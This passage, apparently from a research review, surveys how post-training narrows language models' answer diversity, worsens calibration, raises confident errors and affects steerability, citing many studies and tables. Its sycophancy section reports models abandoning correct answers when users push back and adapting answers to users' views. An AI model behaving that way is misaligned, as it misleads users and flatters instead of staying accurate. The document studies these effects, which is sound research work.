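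On IFEval, 83 per cent of the loss in variety persisted among correct answers. The share was between 57 and 64 per cent on maths, but only 38 per cent on one programming benchmark (MBPP) and less than 10 per cent on another (HumanEval), so most of the variety lost in programs was broken code.

Even the base model's correct answers to school maths problems varied little. It solved a GSM8K problem in about 8.5 of 16 attempts, but the effective number of distinct answers among those correct attempts was only 1.7. For the post-trained models, this number was between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the six tasks. A reader would find it hard to notice a drop this small.

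How varied the answers are can still matter to software that samples many answers and takes the most common one. This voting raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, mostly because Think was already right 93 per cent of the time and had little left to gain. A set of algebra problems gives a fairer comparison, because RL-Zero-Math and a Think model with its reasoning suppressed both scored about 49 per cent on it. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for the Think model.

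### Switching off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training has built the narrow range of Think models' answers into the weights, and that the reasoning format does not cause it. To test whether writing out a chain of reasoning makes the answers similar, they inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so that the model went straight to its answer. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems, but variety stayed about the same on GSM8K and rose only slightly on contested questions and stories.

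Their detailed figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. With reasoning suppressed, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The paper's text nevertheless describes no recovery on any task. The extra variety may not be very useful, and some of it probably came from bad summaries, since the share of CNN/DailyMail summaries that the judge preferred to the reference dropped by 48 points. Still, the increase shows that the same weights can produce quite different amounts of variety depending on how the answer begins.

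### Studies that blame preference training

Before the Olmo 3 study, preference training was usually suspected of making answers less varied. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested RLHF in the strict sense by comparing an SFT version of Llama 7B with a version trained further by PPO. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied in wording and embedding distance, but did not differ meaningfully in variety on the NLI measure.

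Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts. RLHF reduced variety here too, but only slightly. To test whether the reward model alone could explain this, they sampled 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On measures of wording and embedding distance, these summaries were about as varied across posts as the SFT model's own, or more so. Selecting for high scores therefore doesn't by itself make summaries of different posts more alike, so the PPO training is the more likely cause.

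Two of their findings limit what anyone should conclude about RLHF in general. First, initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF had also changed the length of the answers. Second, a stronger KL penalty made the summaries less varied. The formula for the optimum under this penalty predicts the opposite, so these runs presumably did not get close to that optimum.

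The study's comparison of variety doesn't include a base model. It shows that RLHF can remove much of the variety that remains after SFT, but it can't show that SFT removed none. Slocum and colleagues use it as evidence that SFT removed none.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did include base models, and got a different result from the Olmo 3 study on a similar task. They took 53 story prompts from Reddit, each with at least 50 human replies, and generated 50 stories per prompt from five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In every family, the post-trained versions' stories were less varied than the base versions'. They also measured each stage of post-training separately in two older Olmo families, where DPO had the largest effect on variety, SFT a smaller one, and RLVR hardly any.

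Base models given only the story prompt often produced degenerate text or something other than a story, so Peeperkorn and colleagues added the first 20 tokens of a human story to every prompt, with a different opening for each of the 50 samples. The different openings added some variety to every model's output, which probably makes the gap between base and post-trained models look smaller than it would be for an identical prompt.

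Their evidence against DPO comes mainly from recall, the share of human stories within the region covered by a model's stories, and from Mauve, which compares the overall distributions of human and generated text. Measures computed separately for each prompt, including the Vendi score, decline more steadily from stage to stage. Recall is the right measure of whether a model covers the range of what people write, but a model could lose recall at DPO by drifting away from Reddit's style of fiction, even if its own stories stayed as different from each other as before.

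The disagreement about stories may come partly from the choice of measure and partly from the SFT data, since Olmo 3 learned from newer teacher models. The studies also used different sampling settings. Neither study isolates these causes, so the safest reading is that SFT and DPO can each greatly reduce variety, and that how much each contributes depends on the training recipe.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also gave post-trained models the same plain text as the base models, without a chat template. The post-trained models' answers varied less with the template. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that templates reduce variety even at high temperatures.

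A base model can help restore some of the variety lost in tuning. Peeperkorn and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities that the base and tuned versions of a model gave each candidate token. Answers to the same prompt became more varied in four of the five model families, and quality held up. The gains were modest, and the method requires running two models at once.

### Narrowing one token at a time

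All these measures compare finished answers. The branching factor instead uses the model's probabilities as it writes. It is the effective number of choices for the next token, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. Unlike comparisons of whole texts, it can show where in an answer the choices disappear.

Yang (2026) finds in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that post-training concentrates probability most sharply near the start of an answer, while base models begin with many options open. The three stories about Dr. Amelia fit this pattern. In both kinds of model, the branching factor falls as the text gets longer.

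Part of this later decline does not come from post-training. Yang replaced the beginning of a model's own output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more of its own text, in both base and post-trained models. Each sentence a model writes limits what can sensibly follow. For Olmo 2, Yang uses the DPO checkpoint as the post-trained model, so that comparison with the base model measures the combined effect of SFT and DPO.

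Small differences per token add up quickly. *When RL Fails after SFT* gives an example in which SFT alone is responsible. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three SFT checkpoints on 500 maths problems:

| SFT checkpoint | Entropy per token | Solved at first attempt (%) | Extra solved with repeated attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.281 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| Moderately trained | 0.184 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
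| Overtrained | 0.024 | 15.8 | 11.2 |

A 100-token text has the equivalent of about 98 million equally likely versions at an entropy of 0.184 per token, compared with 11 at 0.024. Most of the 98 million presumably differ only in wording. The overtrained model did slightly better at first, but with repeated attempts it solved 27.0 per cent of the problems, while the moderately trained model solved 30.5 per cent. The length of SFT therefore matters as well as the data used.

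Variety in tokens and variety in whole answers can change independently. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the two and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. This is another reason two studies of the same training stages can reach different results and both be right, since they may measure different kinds of variety.

### Tasks that require unpredictability

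Some tasks call for varied answers. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, with each move equally likely, because an opponent can exploit any habit. A player who chooses rock 60 per cent of the time will lose 60 per cent of games to someone who always plays paper.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested this game along with hide-and-seek, random number generation and creative writing. Base models consistently did better than their post-trained versions on all four tasks. The games and random numbers provide the clearest evidence because probability theory defines the right answer, so the results don't depend on a judge's taste. Reinforcement learning usually left GX-Chen and colleagues' small model producing the same number every time, which is an extreme version of this failure.

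The result for creative writing is compatible with the 97 per cent win rate in the Olmo 3 study because the two studies measured different things. West and Potts chose tasks that call for unpredictable output, while the Olmo 3 judge picked the better of two stories. A polished story about an expected subject would do well in the Olmo 3 comparison but badly on West and Potts's tasks.

The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* tests whether models can imitate the differences between individual people. Models trained on human or AI preferences generally showed less conceptual variety than base or instruction-tuned ones. But no model came close to the variety of a human group, so switching to a base model isn't enough for a researcher who wants to simulate survey respondents.

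### Counting only the good answers

Random characters would score extremely well on most measures of variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety is worth little unless the answers meet some standard of quality. They propose a measure called effective semantic diversity, which counts only good answers that differ in meaning.

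Their main test uses 108 programming prompts that describe a function's input but leave open what the function should compute. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same results on every test input, so no embedding model or judge is needed. In its simplest form, the measure is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs sampled.

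Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run and all 8 are different. It scores 8/32, or 0.25. If a post-trained model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 run but only 16 are different, it scores 16/32, or 0.5. The post-trained model produces twice as many different working programs, even though nearly half of those that run are duplicates.

Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models from the Llama and Tülu families. They also tested 100 story prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini to judge both quality and similarity. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, where a positive number means the later stage was more varied. The measure that ignores quality is embedding distance for programs and the judge's similarity score for stories.

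| Comparison | Ignoring quality | Counting quality |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, base to RL | −2.12 | +1.54 |
| Programs, SFT to DPO | −1.52 | +0.39 |
| Programs, SFT to RL | −2.29 | +2.49 |
| Stories, base to RL | −5.68 | +3.91 |
| Stories, SFT to DPO | −1.61 | +0.96 |
| Stories, SFT to RL | −4.67 | +2.76 |

Every sign reverses, although the gain from SFT to DPO on programs is small and could be chance. "RL" covers several training methods because Shypula and colleagues label each model by its last or strongest method. They did not pair Tülu models with Meta's own post-trained ones, so the rows from SFT to RL compare Tülu 3's SFT checkpoints with its final models, which had gone through both DPO and RLVR.

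Among valid programs alone, preference-trained models had more duplicates than SFT models, which agrees with the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3. The preference-trained models still score higher because they produce more valid programs, which more than makes up for the duplicates.

The result for stories depends more heavily on how the measure weighs quality. The measure scores each pair of stories by multiplying their two quality ratings by their dissimilarity. If both ratings rise from 0.5 to 0.9, their product rises from 0.25 to 0.81, so the score would go up even if dissimilarity fell by two-thirds. Someone who cares less about polish, or who disagrees with GPT-4.1 mini about what polish is, could reach the opposite conclusion from the same stories.

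Effective diversity is the right measure for a programmer who generates 32 candidates and discards the ones that crash. A teacher who wants to know how similar thirty essays on one topic will be needs a different measure, because nobody removes the weak essays before the class hands them in. Embedding distance between ordinary answers, or a comparison with essays that people wrote unaided, would be more informative.

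## Factual errors, confidence and points of view

Post-training makes a model's answers more alike, and it often raises the model's confidence by more than its accuracy. A model that names the same film director in all sixteen runs may still be wrong.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be correct. If further training raised its confidence in those answers to 95 per cent but left the answers unchanged, the model would be overconfident by 15 percentage points. Confidence here means a number computed from the model's probabilities, not the tone of its writing.

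*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy before and after post-training. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match much worse. Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI compared only the start and end of post-training, so we can't tell whether SFT or RLHF caused the change.

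Letter probabilities are hard to apply to written answers, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence, so if 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the confidence is 70 per cent. The questions covered trivia and maths, and every prompt included five worked examples.

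Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one lineage built on Mistral 7B, the DPO checkpoint was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT checkpoints were better calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Suppose a model gives its main answer a probability of 70 per cent on questions where that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. If all other answers count as one alternative, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60 per cent would cut the loss to 0.673, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. SFT uses the same loss, so the same explanation applies.

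Training for reward can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. Suppose three possible answers have a 40, 35 and 25 per cent chance of being right. A model that gives each answer in those proportions is calibrated, and it is right 34.5 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the first answer is right 40 per cent of the time, so it gets more reward from an automatic check, but its measured confidence is 100 per cent. Test scoring can also encourage confident guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

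SFT can also harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning led to overconfidence on MMLU whichever dataset the developers had used. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test and the theory predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data.

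### Confident errors at each training stage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the wrong answers that models gave with high confidence. They asked 22,267 short factual questions and had each model write the most probable token at every step. They counted an answer as a confident error if it was wrong and the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 meets this threshold because the cube root of their product is 0.953, even though the probability of the whole answer is only 0.86.

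The table shows their results for the lineage of Tülu 3 8B, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Checkpoint | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Confident and right (% of questions) | Average tokens in a wrong answer | Confident answers that were wrong (%) | Effective options for first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28 | 6.49 | 2.6 | 4 | 38 |
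| SFT | 1.16 | 13.25 | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| DPO | 2.79 | 21.29 | 3.5 | 12 | 9 |
| RLVR | 3.83 | 24.62 | 3.2 | 13 | 7 |

After RLVR, the model made confident errors on 3.83 per cent of the questions, 13.7 times the base model's rate. SFT quadrupled the rate, and DPO added the most percentage points. Much of the increase came from the model being confident more often, including when it was right. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose about threefold, from 4 to 13 per cent.

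Answer length can distort this measure. In a Mistral 7B lineage, the SFT checkpoint wrote full sentences and had a lower rate of confident errors (0.06 per cent) than its base model (0.84 per cent). Words such as "the" and "official" have plausible alternatives, which lowers the average probability even if the name in the sentence is nearly certain. This problem is much smaller for the Tülu 3 checkpoints because their answers are all about three tokens long, though the base model's are slightly shorter.

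As a second control, Huang and colleagues looked at only the first token, where length has no effect. The effective number of options for that token fell from 38 to 7 in the Tülu 3 lineage. It also fell in the Mistral SFT checkpoint, so that model's low count of confident errors doesn't mean it had become more cautious. Some of the decline may reflect wording rather than facts, since a tuned model may start its answers in a more fixed way.

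The prompt format also affects the number of confident errors. Huang and colleagues gave base models two solved examples and tuned models a chat template. In a separate test of three released models, they removed the template, which eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral 7B, two-thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85 per cent for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase, but their counts only narrowly support that for Mistral and don't support it for the other two models.

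Their tables are also inconsistent. One lists 1,768 confident errors for the tuned Qwen3 8B and another lists 924. They also differ on whether tuning raised or lowered the overall accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. Confident errors increase in every version, so the increase is much more certain than any exact multiple.

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so the training objective always favors greater confidence. Huang and colleagues tested this effect on Mistral 7B by comparing ordinary DPO with a version that caps the gap. After eight passes through the data, the ordinary model made 2,409 confident errors and the capped one 1,559. After a single pass, the counts were 1,630 and 1,591. Leaving the gap uncapped therefore adds many confident errors in a long training run but few in a short one.

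### Fewer inventions, but less warning

InstructGPT makes up information less often on tasks such as summarising, which is compatible with a rise in confident errors. When a model summarises an article, the facts are in the prompt, and post-training can teach the model to keep to them. Answering a trivia question depends mostly on facts learned in pretraining, and post-training may add few new ones while making the model more definite about its answers.

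Total errors can also fall while confident errors rise. Suppose a base model makes 40 errors in 100 answers, 2 of them confident, and its post-trained version makes 20, 8 of them confident. The second model is wrong half as often, but software that accepts every confident answer would let through four times as many mistakes. Similarly, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks the truth over common misconceptions, but post-training damaged its calibration. OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained any of the TruthfulQA questions.

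Asking a tuned model the same question again is a weak safeguard against wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers at temperature 0.7, tuned models repeated the same wrong answer in about 68 per cent of cases. Rewording the question may reveal more. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that answers from the RLHF-trained chat version of Llama 2 depend more on how a question is phrased than the base model's answers do.

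### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have usually blamed preference training, because people may reward answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) offers some support for this explanation. During reinforcement learning against a preference model, a model with 52 billion parameters increasingly adapted its feedback and answers to the user's views, but it showed no clear trend in repeating users' mistakes.

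Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy before and after preference training in three open lineages. They used three tests, in which other language models graded most of the written answers:

- **Rebuttals:** a user disputes correct answers to maths and medical questions, sometimes with justifications and citations. The score is the share of correct answers that the model gives up.
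- **Opinions:** a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A score of 50 per cent is neutral.
- **Advice:** a user asks for personal advice. The score reflects how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Base (%) | SFT (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
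|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
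| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. SFT raised the advice score much more, by 27 to 35 points. The biggest increase after SFT came from RLVR, which added 11.7 points to Olmo 3's score on opinions.

This is good evidence against preference training as the main direct cause in these three models. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO and SmolLM3 used APO, a related method. Preference training may also have had an indirect effect, since models that had already been through it wrote many of the SFT examples and SFT may have passed on their habits, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The base models' scores are the least reliable, since those models received a different prompt and produced more malformed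 answers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help explain why earlier studies disagreed. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, using only multiple-choice questions, and measured separately how strongly a user's claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its original answer. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3. The right answer leads by ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. If the user says "I think the answer is B", naming the wrong option, and this reduces the lead by 1, the model changes its answer. A post-trained model that starts at 0.98 and 0.01 has a lead of 4.6, so the same reduction leaves its answer unchanged. It looks less sycophantic only because it was more confident, and it would be just as unlikely to change a wrong answer it held with the same confidence.

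Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and usually ranked the sources of those claims in the same order as its post-trained versions did. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave them up more often than its base at the same level of certainty. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

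The base models in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test gave up well over half of their correct answers, which seems to contradict this. But those models wrote out their answers and then faced a series of arguments, whereas Yao and colleagues used an objection with no reason given and recorded only a single-letter answer. A base model may keep its answer when the objection gives no reason and abandon it when the text that follows argues for a different one.

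### Default viewpoints and steering

Some questions have several reasonable answers, depending on a person's values. Post-training made Olmo 3's answers to such questions much more alike. This does little harm if the model can still argue for another view when a user asks. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training can also damage that ability.

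The researchers used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism. For each of six differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, for twelve runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1. All training used multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose which answer counted as preferred, so even the RLHF runs did not learn from new human judgments.

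With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new multiple-choice question, including questions about work and family, subjects the researchers had left out of training. At first the models could follow an explicit instruction to answer from either side, but as training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction said. In the DPO and RLHF runs, a weaker KL penalty made the models even less able to follow these instructions.

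The effect also appeared in free-text answers, but later in training. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option in multiple-choice tests could still generate arguments for it. Such tests may therefore exaggerate how much of the effect a user would notice.

Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given view, without asking them to adopt it. Performance on this task fell along with steerability, so most failures looked like an inability to match a view to an answer rather than a refusal. Brief training on the matching task alone raised the Llama model's steerability from near zero to over 90 per cent while largely preserving its trained default viewpoint. The similar wording of the two tasks may account for part of the recovery, but the result suggests that a developer can keep a default viewpoint without making the model unable to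 express others.

The experiment shows what strong, one-sided training can do. The size of the effect in released assistants is unknown, because developers normally train on many goals at once and GPT-4.1 mini had been through OpenAI's post-training before the experiment.

The researchers also propose adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective, alongside the usual KL penalty. It grows as the mix of viewpoints in a model's answers moves away from a mix the developer has chosen. Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one view 99 per cent of the time and the developer wants an even split. If the two penalties are equally strong, the optimal split is about 91 to 9. In a preliminary test on an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, the method moved the mix of views on one cultural difference closer to its target, while ordinary rewards pushed the model to one side of a second cultural difference.

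## How much of the difference the base model already contained

In the experiment on everyday dilemmas, a little extra training restored a Llama model's ability to answer from viewpoints it had seemed to lose, so much of that ability had probably survived. Many researchers similarly argue that post-training as a whole mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls its version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means post-training. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. If this is right, some of an assistant's less welcome habits, such as repeating the same ideas, may also come from the base model.

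### A thousand examples

If post-training mainly teaches a format, a few good examples should be enough to teach it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time. Against DaVinci003, an RLHF-trained OpenAI model, the figure was 65 per cent. These systems had different base models, so the figures are weak evidence of how much each system's post-training contributed. A better comparison is with the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. People tended to prefer LIMA's answers,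 although it was trained on about a fiftieth as many examples.

In further tests on a smaller LLaMA, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold did not improve the answers, but filtering the examples for quality and style did. LIMA, trained only on single exchanges, failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46.

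LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a usable assistant. More training may still help, since people preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57 per cent of the time. The content of the examples also matters. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The specialised models did far better on school maths and multi-step questions.

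### How many word choices change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined token by token how post-training affects a model's output. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's chosen token.

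The chat model's token was the one the base model ranked first 77.7 per cent of the time, and was among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens the base model ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one answer, the base model also ranked first the tokens for the name "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight. The two models differed most near the start of an answer and less as it went on.

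This overlap in token rankings suggests that the chat model's facts came largely from pretraining, but it makes the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. It would have chosen a different token at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer, and any of those choices could have changed the rest of the answer. Ranks also hide changes in confidence. If the base model ranks a token first with a probability of 40 per cent and the chat model gives it 99 per cent, the token counts as unchanged, even though the chat model's answers will vary much less from one run to the next.

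A small number of changed tokens can also have a large effect. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by RLVR. On competition maths, one version's token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 83 per cent of positions, and another's at more than 98 per cent. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions. When the team inserted a small share of the RLVR model's tokens into the base model's solutions, the base model gradually gained the RLVR model's accuracy. Doing the reverse with a similarly small share of tokens reduced the RLVR model's accuracy to the base model's level.

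### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

If the base model already has the knowledge, a good prompt might be able to replace post-training. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with answers in a polished chatbot style, for a total of about 1,000 tokens. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. These are the averages:

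| Base model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

GPT-3 improved similarly when its prompt contained worked examples of summaries. For Llama 2 7B, the style of the examples mattered a great deal, and examples with plain answers raised its average only to 3.18. The researchers still thought tuning might be necessary for programming, maths and tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

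*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and each answer is scored out of 10. The post-trained versions usually did better, sometimes by a lot. With URIAL, the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI has not released to the public, scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the released GPT-4.

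URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges, which partly explains the weakness on follow-ups. With two-turn examples, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the post-trained version's 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

Some of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, which always pick the most probable token and penalise repetition, a Mistral 7B base model scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Zhao and colleagues also tested the Mistral model with only the answers from URIAL's examples, and it did almost as well as with the full examples. With only the questions, it did worse than with no examples.

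### Training on answers alone

The same thing happens in training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models on LIMA's answers but replaced every instruction with an empty string. The models learned what answers look like without learning which answer belongs to which request. Hewitt expected this to produce nonsense, and writes in a blog post on the study that the team ran it as an extreme case to make sure it didn't work.

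It worked surprisingly well. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of a model that had trained on the same data with the instructions included:

| Training or adjustment | Wins, Llama 2 7B (%) | Wins, OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Answers only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School maths only | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems only | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Chess games only | 2.1 | 6.3 |
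| Three hand-written rules | 24.4 | not tested |

The base models could already roughly match answers to requests. Given an instruction, the Llama base model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer to a different instruction 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent for the normally tuned model. The base model fails to produce the right answer because it assigns other kinds of text a higher probability than either answer.

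Suppose a base model is given a request for a tiramisu recipe, and the probability that it continues with a recipe is 1 per cent, with a poem 0.01 per cent, and with another request 20 per cent. If training on answers makes both the recipe and the poem 100 times as likely relative to other text, the recipe goes from one-twentieth as likely as another request to 5 times as likely. The recipe also remains 100 times as likely as the poem, even though the training contained nothing about recipes.

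Even training on a single task made the models follow other instructions. The model trained only on maths solutions usually gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, though it often ended them with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The exception was the model trained on chess, which responded to almost everything with a chess game.

The three rules adjust the base model's probabilities as it writes, without any training. One makes the end of the answer more likely as the text gets longer, another raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, and the third penalises words already used. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10 and 16 per cent. Hewitt and colleagues included this test because a change that affects few tokens is not necessarily simple. A weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, but only a strong player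 would know which of the remaining moves to change.

Two equally good models would each win 50 per cent of the time, so a model that wins 43 per cent is still behind. The Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models use, can show roughly how far behind by converting win rates into differences in score. For Llama, a win rate of 2.4 per cent corresponds to a score 3.7 below the normally tuned model's, and the 43.3 per cent reached by training on answers alone corresponds to a score 0.27 below. Training on answers alone therefore closes about 93 per cent of the gap in score, and the three rules close about 69 per cent.

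We can't tell from the win rate whether the answer-only model is slightly worse on every request, or just as good on most and fails badly on a few kinds. The opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples, so even a tie would not mean that a base model contains everything a modern assistant learns from millions of examples and several further stages of training.

### Bringing out an ability or adding one

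Whether post-training adds abilities depends partly on whether a model that solves a problem only occasionally counts as able to solve it. In the Olmo 3 study of variety, Karouzos and colleagues found that every model, including the base model, solved between 94 and 97 per cent of school maths problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base model solved only a little over half on a single attempt. Post-training seems mostly to have made an existing ability reliable, although for a user who asks once, that is nearly the same as adding it.

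*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how accessible an ability is by the length of the shortest computer program that achieves a given score on a task with the model's help. That length includes any prompt, training examples or weight changes the program needs. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already be in the model.

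Without any adaptation, the three base models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on school maths. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the Olmo 3 32B base model to 72.2 per cent. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed about 5 million bits to reach the best score found for it. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

Post-training also raised the best score. For SmolLM3 3B, it rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on school maths and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on IFEval. Post-training seems to have added ability that the base model lacked, but it is hard to be sure because there may be better programs for the base model that nobody has found. The post-training data also included training material for both tests, which may have made them unusually easy for the post-trained model.

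*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against treating SFT as the method that brings out old abilities and reinforcement learning as the one that discovers new ones. SFT on good enough demonstrations can teach a model to do things it would not have done by itself, and reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only amplify what the base model already does.

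### Where repeated ideas come from

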